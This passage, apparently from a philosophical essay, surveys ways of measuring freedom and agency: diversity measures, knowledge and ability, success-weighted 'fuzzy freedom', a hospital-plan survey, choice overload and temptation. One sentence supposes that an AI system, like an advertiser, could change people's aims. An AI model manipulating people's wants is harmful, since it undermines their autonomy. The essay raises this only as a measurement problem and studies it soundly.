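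Carter could reply that the later effects of two pizzas, or of two train journeys, still overlap more than those of very different choices. But Garnett describes a case in which later effects don't explain the difference in variety. One restaurant offers fifty varieties of wine at lunch, and another offers fifty merlots at dinner, all at the same price and strength. Drinking a Chianti has practically the same physical consequences as drinking a merlot, yet the lunch menu is clearly more varied. Carter claimed only that physical extent approximates variety, but if variety is what we value, we should measure it directly wherever the two differ. In Carter and Costella, Carter allows that his metric may need revising to fit common-sense comparisons.

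### Measuring variety directly

Measures of diversity start from a judgement about how much the options differ. For example, suppose the options are a blue train, a red train and a red car, and a difference in colour counts as 1 and the difference between rail and road as 9. The two trains are 1 apart, the red train is 9 from the car, and the blue train is 10 from the car. We can therefore place the blue train, the red train and the car on a line at 0, 1 and 10.

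Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of Choice: A Comparison of Different Rankings of Opportunity Sets*, proposed comparing sets by their range. When the options lie on a line, the range is the distance between the two extremes. Our set has a range of 10, and the red train adds nothing to it because it lies between the other two options. When options differ in several dimensions, the range is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.

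Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, objects that range gives odd results for freedom of speech. If opinions lie on a scale from left to right, people who may express only the two extremes have as much freedom as people who may also express everything in between. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this, arguing that a country's freedom of speech depends mainly on which extreme opinions it allows. But van Hees points out that a country that bans only extreme right-wing opinions would then have less free speech than one that bans everything except the two extremes.

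Range also requires distances that we may not be able to measure. Most biologists would agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but probably not that it differs exactly twice as much. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, therefore use only the order of the differences. Their rule compares the most dissimilar pair in each set. If walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, adding a bike and a car to those two makes the set no better. They suggest breaking such ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pairs, which would let the red train add something to the set's value.

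In *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (2000), Pattanaik and Xu themselves try to remedy simple counting by counting groups of similar options. We judge each pair to be either similar or dissimilar, then divide the set into the fewest groups whose members are all similar to one another. If the trains are similar and the car is similar to neither, there are two groups, so adding the red train rightly doesn't raise the count. But the method treats all dissimilar pairs alike. Van Hees notes that, by this measure, a blue train and a red bus offer as much freedom of choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

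The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Diversity* (1992) uses the distances themselves, in a formula that builds up a set's score from the scores of smaller sets:

V(A) = max [V(A − x) + d(x, A − x)].

A − x is the set without option x, and d is the distance from x to the nearest remaining option. For each x, we add d to the score of A − x, and the largest total is the score of the whole set. A set with one option scores 0, and a pair scores the distance between its members. For our set, removing the blue train gives 9 + 1 = 10, removing the car gives 1 + 9 = 10, and removing the red train gives 10 + 1 = 11. The set therefore scores 11, which is 1 more than the blue train and the car score without the red train.

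In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), Nehring and Clemens Puppe replace distances with attributes. Each attribute has a weight, and a set's score is the total weight of the attributes found in at least one of its options. The formula has the same structure as Kreps's, with attributes in place of future tastes. Suppose rail and road each have a weight of 9, and blue and red each have a weight of 1. The blue train and the red car together have all four attributes, so they score 20 and the red train adds nothing. We could give the red train credit by adding "being a red train" as an attribute.

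Patrick Suppes's *The Nature and Measurement of Freedom* (1996) instead applies entropy, the measure on which empowerment is based, to the probabilities that a person will choose each option.

| Measure | Blue train and red train | Blue train and red car | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Range | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Groups of similar options | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weitzman's formula | 1 | 10 | 11 |
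| Weighted attributes | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| Entropy, with equal chances (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |

Entropy doesn't measure how different the options are. Bervoets and Gravel criticise biologists for using it, because a world divided equally between two species of fly has the same entropy as one divided equally between chimpanzees and seahorses. Entropy can also fall when someone gains an option. Suppose a commuter uses the blue train and the car equally often. A red train with better seats then starts running, and she takes it 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. Her entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.57, although she can still do everything she could before. We can avoid this by using the highest entropy that any probabilities could produce, but for n options that maximum is log₂ n, which ranks sets exactly as counting does.

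Weighted attributes are the most adaptable of these measures. Garnett thinks that any genuine addition must increase variety at least slightly, because no two options are exactly alike. We can ensure this by giving every option an attribute of its own with a small weight w. This adds nw to the value of a set of n options, so the total combines variety and number, as Garnett recommends. If these individual attributes are the only ones, the measure just counts options. The drawback is that almost any ranking will depend on the weights we choose.

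### The four holidays

It would be better to derive a measure from conditions everyone accepts, as Pattanaik and Xu did for counting options. Van Hees tried to revise their axioms to account for how much options differ, but found that natural revisions contradict each other.

Suppose the possible options are holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks, and the distance between two holidays is the difference in their length. Consider this condition: when we add one of two new options to the same set, the one further from the set adds more freedom, and if they are equally far away they add the same amount. Let an option's distance from a set be its distance from the nearest member. No transitive ranking can satisfy the condition, as these comparisons show:

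- Start with {1, 4}. The two-week and three-week holidays are each one week from the nearest member, so {1, 2, 4} ~ {1, 3, 4}.
- Start with {3, 4}. The one-week holiday is two weeks away and the two-week holiday only one, so {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
- Start with {2, 4}. The one-week and three-week holidays are each one week from the nearest member, so {1, 2, 4} ~ {2, 3, 4}.

The first two comparisons imply that {1, 2, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}, which contradicts the third.

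The contradiction arises because distance to the nearest member leaves out the rest of the set. Adding a one-week holiday to {2, 4} extends the range, while adding a three-week holiday only fills a gap, but the condition treats them alike because both are one week from the nearest member. Weitzman's formula avoids the contradiction by dropping the tie in the third comparison. It gives {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} a score of 4 and {2, 3, 4} a score of 3. Dropping the tie seems right, because a holiday that extends the range adds more variety than one that fills a gap of the same size.

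Van Hees also tries other ways of measuring how far an option is from a set. Using the distance to the furthest member, or a weighted average of the distances to the nearest and furthest, leads to similar contradictions with slightly different axioms. Adding up the distances to all the members produces a consistent ranking, but an unconvincing one. If we have the blue train at 0 and the red car at 10, we could add either a bus at 5 or a train in a slightly paler blue at −0.1. The bus's distances add up to 5 + 5 = 10, and the pale train's to 0.1 + 10.1 = 10.2. By this measure, the pale train adds more freedom than the bus, even though it is almost identical to the blue train.

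We might rule this out with a further axiom that a near-duplicate never adds more than an option clearly different from everything in the set. But the rule about distances requires the pale train to add more, so no ranking satisfies both. These results show only that we can't combine number and variety by repairing the independence axiom in these ways, and van Hees takes them as a reason to pursue approaches such as Nehring and Puppe's.

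### Infinitely many futures

A person's future can usually vary continuously, so the set of futures open to her is infinite unless we group some of them together. Suppose Lena can leave for work at any instant between 8:00 and 9:00, while Tom has to leave between 8:00 and 8:01. Both sets of options are infinite, so we can't tell them apart by counting.

Carter's grid makes the number finite, but the size of the cells can affect the answer. Suppose other people block two of the four movements that a person could make in each minute. Over three minutes she can follow 2³ = 8 of the 4³ = 64 possible paths, which gives a ratio of 1/8 if every path has the same weight. If we describe the same situation in half-minutes, and she again has two of four movements in each, she can follow 64 of 4,096 paths and the ratio is 1/64.

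Range works for infinite sets. Lena's range is 60 minutes and Tom's is 1, but someone who could leave only at eight or at nine would also have a range of 60. Counting groups of similar options also works if finitely many groups cover the set. If departures up to ten minutes apart count as similar, Lena has six groups and Tom has one.

Weitzman's formula gives no finite answer for Lena's hour or Tom's single minute, so it can't rank them. The two ends of Lena's hour are 60 minutes apart. Adding the midpoint contributes 30. The midpoints of the two halves add 15 each, or another 30, and the next four midpoints add 7.5 each, which is 30 again. The total grows without limit as more midpoints are added, and the same happens for Tom's minute.

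Entropy also grows without limit as we divide time more finely, but the difference between two people's scores can stay fixed. If every departure time is equally likely, halving the intervals adds one bit to both scores, so Lena always has log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits more than Tom. Weighted attributes give a finite score whenever the weights of all the attributes have a finite total, which they don't if every departure time has its own attribute with the same positive weight. When there are infinitely many options, we therefore have to replace the part of the measure that rewards sheer number with something like volume.

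### Whose similarities?

All the measures of variety depend on someone's view of which differences are large. A railway photographer might care a great deal about a train's colours and hardly at all about whether she travels by road or rail. Suppose she counts a difference in colour as 9 and the difference between rail and road as 1. The range of the two trains then rises from 1 to 9, and that of the red train and the red car falls from 9 to 1, so she would rank the two sets in the opposite order from a commuter.

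Sugden (2003), in *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, argues that any measure of opportunity, whether it uses Carter's physical units or any others, must either divide up the options arbitrarily or make assumptions about what people might normally or reasonably want to choose. Every measure that isn't arbitrary is therefore biased against people who are original. If we value opportunity partly because it lets people develop in ways nobody expected, a measure based on normal wants will miss part of what we value.

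This objection can be partly answered. In Carter and Costella, Carter says neutrality is a matter of degree, so a measure can be neutral between many ethical views without being neutral between all of them. Even an imperfect point of view can be good enough to detect large changes. Garnett imagines a dictator who at first permits only what he considers valuable, and later permits a wide variety of other things. Although the dictator decides what counts as variety, his subjects are almost certainly better placed than before.

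Some comparisons also hold from several points of view. The blue train and the red car have a range of 10 for both commuters and photographers, and the other two pairs have a smaller range for both groups. We could accept only the rankings on which all plausible points of view agree, much as Foster's effective freedom includes only rankings that hold under every preference a person might have. This would leave many sets unranked, but we wouldn't have to choose between the commuter's and the photographer's points of view.

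This doesn't help someone whose point of view nobody has thought to include, and that is the person Sugden is most concerned about. We can't list unforeseen points of view in advance. If we allowed for every conceivable one, we could compare sets only by inclusion, as with effective freedom when any preference is possible.

Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, proposes a conception of opportunity that doesn't require specifying option sets, and suggests assessing fair distribution by real income. An advantage of using income is that people decide for themselves which differences are worth paying for, so the photographer can wait for the red train without persuading anybody that it is a separate option. But Omar and Paul both had £100 a week, and Paul still couldn't both eat well and get about town. An account based on their incomes would need another way to record that difference.

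## Whether a future must be known to count

Even after agreeing on a list of options, we have to decide whether to count those that a person could reach but doesn't know how to reach. Suppose Nadia is alone in a room whose door opens if she types 4071 on a keypad, but she doesn't know the code. Nothing stops her from pressing those four keys in that order and walking out, but she can't choose that sequence as a way to get out.

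### Is she free to leave?

Garnett traces a negative view of freedom from Hobbes to Steiner, Carter and Kramer. On the simplest version of this view, Nadia is free to leave and only lacks information, because nobody physically prevents her from typing the code, 4071. A defender can say that telling someone a code is a different kind of help from unlocking a door.

Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, uses a similar case against Carter. A prisoner is in a cell with a seven-digit combination lock. Carter identifies both acts and freedoms with bodily movements, so he must count typing the right digits and opening the lock as a single freedom. If the prisoner has that freedom, his captors have failed to imprison him. If he lacks it, he isn't free to press certain keys, although nothing stops him from pressing them. Garnett rejects both conclusions and argues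 that one movement can involve several freedoms. For example, a footballer who faces an open goal in the last minute, with his team losing 4–0, is free to score but not to win the match.

Most negative theorists, including Carter, can reply that ignorance is a constraint when other people cause it, so a jailer who keeps the keypad code secret makes Nadia unfree. But if she had shut herself in by accident and nobody was to blame for her ignorance, she would count as free to leave, even though she still wouldn't know the code.

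Carter could also say that the door's opening is an effect of pressing the keys, and he counts only foreseeable effects. Nadia would then be free to type 4071, but leaving would not count. Garnett objects that this restriction is arbitrary for someone who denies that ignorance in general reduces freedom. It also conflicts with the simple negative view, because learning the code would make the effect foreseeable and so increase Nadia's freedom without anyone removing an obstacle.

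Garnett favours accounts close to a simple test: a person is free to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This test helps to keep the number of freedoms finite without Carter's grid. Nobody can move an arm along a path specified down to the last particle, so movements count only down to the finest ones the person can control. Similarly, someone may happen to score a goal just as an asteroid hits a distant star, but "scoring as the asteroid hits" adds no freedom, because he wouldn't know how to do it on purpose. Human control has no sharp limit, though. Someone who can always stop her hand within a centimetre of a mark may stop it within a millimetre half the time, so the test still needs a rule about how reliable success must be.

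### Two ways of being able

According to Carter (2022), in *Freedom Without Trimmings*, Kramer holds that a person is free to do something if she is able to do it. The disagreement about Nadia then depends on what "able" means. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, distinguishes two senses. Nadia can open the door *effectively*, because some decision she could make, such as to type 4071, would open it. To be able to open it *transparently*, she must also know which decision would do so. If 4071 happened to be the first code she would try, she would pass the simple test by luck, but she still wouldn't be transparently able to leave.

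Knowing how to do something is different from believing that one can. Schwarz's example is Dotty, who, like Kathy in the unlocked shed, wrongly believes that her only door is locked. She can leave in both senses, because she would know what to do if she learned that leaving was possible. Now suppose there are three doors, only one of them unlocked, and trying a wrong one would set off an alarm and lock the right one. Dotty can then leave only by luck. Schwarz adds that "open the door" would be reasonable advice in the first room, but in the second she would need to know which one.

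Defining agency by the futures a person can foresee leaves unclear which kind of knowledge matters. If knowing how to reach a future is enough, Dotty's first room counts as open, and so does refusal for the man with the broken heart chip, who knows how to disobey but thinks it would kill him. If the person must believe the future is possible, neither counts as open.

### Options and what the chooser is sure of

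Decision theory gives a further reason to describe options in terms of what a person knows. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes a doctor who can give a patient one of three drugs for a minor skin condition. The first would relieve it. Of the other two, one would cure it and one would kill him, but she doesn't know which is which. She should give the first drug. But she knows that she can cure him, because one of the drugs would do it. If "cure the patient" were on her list of options, it would rank highest, and she couldn't follow the theory's recommendation. Her options therefore can't be described using facts she is unsure of.

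For the same reason, "type the right code" isn't one of Nadia's options, but "type 4071" and "type 4072" seem to be. Schwarz (2020) argues in *Objects of Choice* that even these descriptions assume too much, because Nadia can't be certain that her fingers will move as she intends. If an option must be something she could become certain of doing just by deciding to do it, we might describe the option as "try to type 4071" instead, but she could be unsure even of what she had decided.

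A list of options must also distinguish every act the person could perform, which conflicts with the requirement to leave out whatever she is unsure of. Schwarz takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a marksman adjusts his stance to the wind. The marksman is in effect choosing between thousands of settings of his joints, and he couldn't be sure of everything in a description precise enough to pick out one of them. "Try to hit the target" requires him to be sure of less, but it doesn't distinguish between thousands of different acts.

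Schwarz resolves the conflict by treating options as labels that describe nothing. Each label stands for an internal state that can set off an act, and the agent learns from experience what tends to follow. A robot might expect choosing label X to move it left with probability 0.8 and leave it in place with probability 0.2. New information about the floor can change these probabilities without changing the label.

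This works for a theory of choice, but it makes counting options a poor measure of agency. An engineer and a newcomer who can press the same buttons on a control panel would have the same number of options, although the engineer can bring about far more on purpose. To capture the difference, we have to count the futures each could aim for and measure how reliably they would achieve them.

### Weighting by the chance of success

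Cote proposes a measure of this kind, "fuzzy freedom". Like Foster's generalisation of counting, it adds up the degrees to which options belong to a set. Here the degree is the chance that the person would succeed if she intended to:

F = Σ P(success at x, given that she intends x).

Cote says Garnett's prisoner has the option of leaving, but that it is barely accessible. Suppose Nadia's keypad allows only 100 attempts and there are 10,000 possible codes. Her chance of getting out is then 0.01. If each future is weighted by her chance of reaching it, staying and leaving add up to 1.01, while counting the futures gives 2. Learning the first digit would raise her chance of getting out to 0.1, and learning the second as well would raise it to 1. Learning the last two digits after that would only save her time.

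The score also depends on the time allowed. If the keypad never locked and each attempt took five seconds, she could try every code in under 14 hours, so leaving within a day would score 1. Trying every code on the lock in Garnett's cell could take 19 months.

Carter's measure also uses probabilities, but it counts the expected number of options that nobody prevents. Cote shows the difference by imagining an enemy who reads his victim's mind and blocks whatever she intends to do. Suppose she has ten options, is equally likely to intend each, and the enemy blocks the one she intends 90% of the time. Each option then has a 9% chance of being blocked, so the expected number of open options is 9.1. But whichever option she intended, she would succeed only 10% of the time, so her fuzzy freedom is 1, which better describes how much she can do.

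### Futures that stay out of sight

The chance of success doesn't reflect every kind of ignorance. The table shows how Mira's usual score of 0.5 for nursing changes in several situations, assuming she cannot discover any lie. The last column gives nursing no weight unless she is aware of it and believes it is possible.

| Situation | Chance of success if she tried | With foresight also required |
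|---|---|---|
| She knows about the course and how to apply | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Her employer gives her a false deadline, so she would apply too late | 0 | 0 |
| Her employer tells her that the school has closed | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nursing has never occurred to her | 0.5 | 0 |
| A campaign convinces her that nursing is beneath her | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She would send the form only 60% of the time after resolving to | 0.3 | 0.3 |

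Both of the employer's lies would keep Mira out of nursing, but only the false deadline would lower her chance of success if she tried. The lie about the closure would stop her from trying, but if she applied anyway, her chance would be the same as before. Weighting futures by the chance of success if tried therefore registers lies about how to do something, but not lies about whether it is possible.

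It also gives full credit to futures that have never occurred to her. Schwarz describes someone who thinks her options are A and B when they are really A and C, and both B and C are better than A. A theory of rational choice shouldn't require her to do C, which she doesn't know about, or B, which she can't do. But C may still count in a measure of what she could do. If she would learn of nursing by asking a colleague one question, a score of 0 for it seems too low. We could instead weight it by her chance of discovering it if she looked for alternatives, which would distinguish her from a villager who has no way to hear of a scholarship.

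### Failing to carry it through

Giving in to temptation also makes people miss futures they know about. In Cote's main example, Willy and Regina can each spend an evening writing job applications, solving logic problems, working on essays or going out drinking. Both think they should work. Regina reliably does what she resolves to do, but Willy usually gives in and goes out. A simple count gives each of them four options.

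Suppose Regina would always succeed at any of the four plans, while Willy would always manage to go out with his friends but would carry out each of the three work plans only 40% of the time. Her score is 4 and his is 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. If his friends left town, Willy would lose the option of going out with them, but he might find it easier to work. His score would rise to 2.4 if his chance of carrying out each work plan became 80%, but fall to 2.1 if it became 70%. Losing the option of going out increases his freedom only if his chances of carrying out the three work plans rise by more than 1 in total.

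Some critics say that weakness of will doesn't reduce Willy's freedom because it is a feature of his mind. Cote replies that other people can cause or exploit it, as when someone waves cocaine in front of an addict. Another objection is that a person is free to do only what she would be certain to achieve. But since nobody is certain to achieve anything, we would then be free only to try, and people can try even impossible things, such as flying to a moon of Jupiter by flapping their arms.

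Carter considered a similar measure but rejected it because he thought we couldn't identify which desires are obstacles without making a value judgement. Cote answers that the measure needs only intentions and probabilities. On this measure, a workaholic who intends to take a holiday but can't stop working loses freedom, whether or not the work is worthwhile.

The reply leaves open when the person must have the intention. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, weak-willed people often change their minds before they give in. By the time Willy goes out, he may intend to drink, so when he drinks, he does what he intends. To count him as failing, the measure has to use his earlier resolution. But then someone who drops a plan for a good reason also counts as failing, unless we judge which changes of mind are reasonable.

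For threats, the measure gives an answer between those of Hobbes and Oppenheim. If fear of eviction meant that Mira would follow through on a decision to report only 30% of the time, reporting would score 0.3. A bluff would have the same effect if she believed it. But a braver tenant facing the same employer would score higher, so the score depends on the tenant's courage as well as the employer's power.

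### Learning and propaganda

If learning alone raises measured agency, a person's score can rise without their gaining any new options. A government could improve the figures by telling people about the few options they have instead of adding any. Anyone using the measure would also have to find out what each person knows. But if knowledge makes no difference, a jailer could replace an ordinary lock with one that opens by a secret code, and the measure would count the prisoner as free because he is physically able to enter the code. That seems much harder to accept. Counting ignorance as a limit only when other people cause it would deal with the jailer, but it would overlook a villager who has never heard of an option that nobody hid from him.

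Propaganda can reduce agency by hiding options or by making it harder for people to carry out their intentions. Cote imagines a corporation that uses advertising to create cravings like an addict's and then triggers them when it suits the company. Texas ran an anti-littering campaign that appealed to people's pride in being Texan. Although the campaign removed no options, Cote argues that even this milder influence may reduce freedom, because a Texan who still wanted to litter might need willpower to do it. By the same measure, other nudges can increase freedom.

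Changing someone's aims is harder to record, whether an advertiser or an AI system does it. To count it as a loss, we would have to estimate what the person would otherwise have wanted and separate manipulation from honest argument. If we leave it out, a more effective campaign can appear to do less damage. A campaign that left Mira wanting to train but wavering could reduce her score for nursing from 0.5 to 0.3. A campaign that removed the wish might leave the score at 0.5, because we would calculate it as if she had decided to apply, and in that case she might no longer be under the campaign's influence.

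## Whether a larger set is better

A government that could measure how many futures are open to people might try to maximise the number. That would make sense only if larger sets were generally better, and most people don't treat "more freedom" and "better" as the same thing.

### Judging hospital plans

Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, Turkey and the United States. Participants read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, two identical men who need the same minor operation and then four days of recovery in hospital. Each can choose only among the hospitals his insurance plan covers. Surgery is equally good everywhere, but each hospital has a percentage rating for its staff other than doctors and another for comfort. For 15 pairs of plans, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital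 was best, and which plan was better, all things considered.

The table shows four of the pairs. A hospital with 80% for staff and 75% for comfort appears as (80, 75). The answers are rounded percentages of participants. The remaining participants said the two plans were equal.

| Plan A | Plan B | A gives more freedom | B gives more freedom | A is the better plan | B is the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
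| One hospital: (80, 80) | One hospital: (60, 60) | 42% | 3% | 87% | 3% |
| One hospital: (80, 75) | The same hospital and (71, 89) | 6% | 79% | 8% | 60% |
| Two hospitals: (70, 90) and (71, 89) | The same two and (20, 30) | 15% | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Three hospitals: (70, 70), (50, 71) and (72, 65) | One hospital: (81, 92) | 69% | 24% | 16% | 73% |

In the last row, most participants said that a plan with three mediocre hospitals gave more freedom than a plan with one good hospital, but most also thought the plan with the good hospital was better.

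Ferreira and colleagues compared each person's 15 answers with the answers that 23 rules would give, and picked the rule that fitted best, allowing for some random answers. When judging freedom, 68% of participants fitted a rule based on size, including 38% who fitted plain counting, while 11% fitted a rule based on the best option. When judging overall welfare, 16% fitted a rule based on size and 37% a rule based on the best option, but no single rule fitted more than 14%. After adjustment for differences between the samples, the share using size to judge freedom ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal.

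The welfare answers count against the indirect utility rule, which values a set at the worth of its best member. In 48% of cases where a participant thought one plan offered more freedom but its best hospital was no better than the other plan's, the participant still rated the freer plan better overall. Of the participants who faced at least one such case, 85% did this at least once. Of the participants who at least once thought the freer plan's best hospital was worse, 34% still preferred that plan at least once.

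A wish to stay flexible can't explain all of this, because participants preferred the freer plan in 40% of the cases where no reasonable change of taste would make its extra hospitals worth choosing. An extra hospital might still help if the others were full, but few patients would want one with a staff rating of 20%. Participants were judging plans for somebody else, with nothing at stake, and no plan had more than three hospitals, so the survey gives better evidence about enlarging other people's small sets of options than about what people want for themselves.

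### What the survey implies for the axioms

Pattanaik and Xu's axiom of indifference between no-choice situations implies that a man with one good hospital is exactly as free as a man with one bad hospital. Only 55% of participants agreed, while 42% said that the man with the better hospital had more freedom. Agreement rose to 65% when each hospital was better than the other in one respect, (80, 80) against (70, 90). Many people therefore seem to let quality affect their judgements of freedom when one option is clearly better. Some may also have found it odd to compare the freedom of two men who had no choice, and judged who was better off instead.

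Strict monotonicity, the axiom that two options give more freedom than one, had more support. Among participants, 79% said that adding (71, 89) to a plan with one hospital increased freedom. But when the plan already had two good hospitals and the new one was terrible, (20, 30), 55% said the addition increased freedom and 15% said it reduced freedom. Sen's example of being beheaded at dawn is a more extreme case of adding a terrible option. *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) proposes a rule for well-being that compares the best options in each set and breaks ties by the number of options that are equally good. Under this rule, if someone has twelve equally good options, adding the chance to be beheaded makes them no better off, but removing one of the twelve makes them worse off. When judging freedom, by contrast, most of the survey's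 participants thought that even the terrible hospital added something.

Three of the survey's pairs happen to bear on independence, which requires that adding the same option to two sets never changes which is freer. When the plans were (80, 80) and (70, 90), 35% of participants saw a difference in freedom. When (80, 75) was added to both, 37% did. When (81, 91), which beats all the others on both ratings, was added as well, 28% did. We would expect this drop if some people follow Foster's weaker axiom, under which a very good new option can turn a difference into a tie. The percentages don't show whether individuals changed their answers in this way.

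Participants gave almost no weight to variety. When two hospitals had nearly identical ratings, 73% said adding another near-duplicate increased freedom, and 75% said the same of adding a clearly different one. Foster defended counting options as a rule for people who know almost nothing about them, but these participants knew the ratings and mostly counted anyway. In that respect, their answers were consistent with Carter's advice to keep the amount of freedom separate from the value of what it allows.

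### The costs of choosing

If freedom and welfare are separate, more freedom can leave someone worse off. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), describes several ways this can happen. Choosing takes time and effort, and it makes people responsible for things that were once beyond their control. Before prenatal testing existed, nobody could blame parents for having a child with a genetic disorder. Once parents can take a test, others may press them to take it and blame them if they don't. They can't return to their earlier position by ignoring the test, because ignoring it is now a choice too. Likewise, if Mira could report the machinery in complete safety, her silence would be harder to excuse after the next accident.

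A long list of options can also make people choose badly. *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026) starts from the benchmark that if people could evaluate every option without effort, a larger set could never lower the best outcome available to them. In practice, people simplify long lists, sometimes before they notice what distinguishes the options, so they may consider a narrower range than a short list would have offered. If agency includes only the futures a person can foresee, a long list could reduce her agency as well as her welfare, because she would foresee fewer futures.

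"Choice overload" is the finding that extra options can make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with what they choose. In the best-known example, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting booth in a Californian supermarket. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, a 2024 review, reports that 60% of passers-by stopped when there were 24 jams and 40% when there were 6. Of those who stopped, 3% bought jam at the larger display and 30% at the smaller one. That makes 18 buyers for every 1,000 passers-by with 24 jams and 120 with 6.

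Later studies often failed to find such an effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined results from 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, found that overload varies substantially with the outcome measured and the circumstances of the choice. Sethuraman, Gázquez-Abad and Martínez-López (2022), in *The effect of retail assortment size on perceptions, choice, and sales*, reviewed 177 studies and found that a 1% increase in the number of products raised net benefits by 0.082% on average, so doubling the range would raise them by about 6%. But "net benefits" here include shops' sales and profits as well as shoppers' satisfaction, so the figure doesn't show how much shoppers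 gained.

People seem to complain more often of too little choice than of too much. Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem* describes a survey by Elena Reutskaja and colleagues in six countries. Russian and Indian participants reported having too much choice only 6% and 5% of the time. Even in the United States, large numbers reported too much choice only when choosing homes or soft drinks. In a 2025 experiment on mental health, *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people given a choice of 4 or 16 self-care exercises were more likely to do one, and more satisfied with their decision, than people offered only one. Someone trying to maximise agency can therefore be fairly confident that adding options helps people who have only one or two, but much less confident that it helps people who already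 have many.

Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, who also worked on the hospital survey, had earlier obtained a result that seems to conflict with it. In the experiments in *On Attitudes to Choice* (Le Lec and Tarroux 2020), participants valued menus of different sizes, on average, at less than the best item alone. According to an earlier version, *On attitude towards choice*, the researchers asked how much money people would accept in place of each menu, and designed the tasks so that complexity was unlikely to explain the result. Neither counting nor the indirect utility rule can explain it either, since under both rules extra options never make a set worse.

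Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the laboratory participants may have feared choosing badly. They also point out that these participants were restricting themselves, whereas in the survey somebody else had set the limits. We might therefore welcome limits that we choose but resent the same limits when others impose them. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, found that the same person's attitude to choice could also differ from menu to menu, depending on how that person ranked the options.

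### Temptation and tying one's own hands

People may also want fewer options because they expect some of them to be tempting. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who picks a menu now and chooses from it later. Each option x has a long-run value u(x) and a tempting pull v(x). The value of menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y can each be any option in A. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. If that isn't the most tempting option, the difference in pull is the cost of resisting.

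For example, Willy and Regina can each spend the evening working or drinking. For both, working has a long-run value of 10 and no pull, and drinking has a long-run value of 4. The pull of drinking is 8 for Willy and 3 for Regina. Willy goes drinking, because 4 + 8 is more than 10, and his menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4. Regina works, but her menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7 because resisting the pull of drinking takes away 3. If working were the only option, each of them would have a menu worth 10. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe two reasons for wanting a smaller menu, which are to avoid giving in, as Willy does, and to save willpower, which Regina uses to resist. Cote's measure, which weights options by the chance of carrying them out, can record Willy's problem but not Regina's, because she always does what she intends.

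Gul and Pesendorfer assume that combining two menus never produces one that is worse than both. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that this assumption excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose Willy is equally likely to crave the pub or the cinema tonight, and will give in if he can and work otherwise. If work is worth 10 and giving in is worth 4, a menu of work and the pub is worth 7 on average, and so is a menu of work and the cinema. But if all three are available, he is sure to give in, so the combined menu is worth only 4.

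The economist Thomas Schelling showed that losing an option can also help someone in a conflict. One of his examples is a company's right to be sued, without which others wouldn't rely on its promises. Similarly, the employer's threat can work only while Mira can still keep quiet. If he knew that she couldn't stop her report from reaching the safety inspector on Friday, he would gain nothing by threatening her.

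One reply to all these cases is that a burdensome option can still add freedom. Willy is free to go drinking, even though he would be better off without that option. People in the survey accepted this distinction, since 55% said that the terrible hospital added freedom but only 25% thought it made the plan better. If this reply is right, counting remains a defensible measure of agency, but maximising agency is harder to justify, because more agency can be worse for the person who has it.

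A more helpful reply is that being able to limit one's own choices is itself an option. Suppose that Willy can't drink without his bank card, and that in the morning he can either keep it or leave it with a friend until the next day. He has three possible plans for the day: keep the card and work, keep it and drink, or leave it and work. Without the friend he would have two, and if someone confiscated the card he would have one. When plans are counted over the whole day, the option to limit himself therefore makes the set larger, while a limit imposed by someone else makes it smaller. This fits the suggestion that people mind limits less when they choose them.

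But leaving the card with the friend helps Willy only if he can't get it back that evening. If the friend would return it on request, Willy would have more options in the evening but no protection. Nobody can have the largest possible set at every moment and also be able to make lasting commitments. Anyone who wants to maximise agency therefore has to decide over what period to measure it, and a whole life seems better than a single evening.

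### Enough options, or the best ones

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, not the largest possible one. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagines a man who falls into a pit with enough food and water to keep him alive. The man can decide when to eat and sleep, but he has no choices that matter, and adding any number of trivial options wouldn't make his life autonomous. Raz's test of adequacy is whether someone's options, taken together, allow him to exercise "all the capacities human beings have innate drive to exercise", or to decline to develop any of them. These include the drives to move about, use one's imagination and form attachments.

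On this view, there is a strong reason to enlarge a set that is too small, but autonomy gives no reason to keep enlarging one that is already adequate. A government following this view would help the man in the pit before it offered a wealthy professional a fifth career, even if helping the professional would add more futures.

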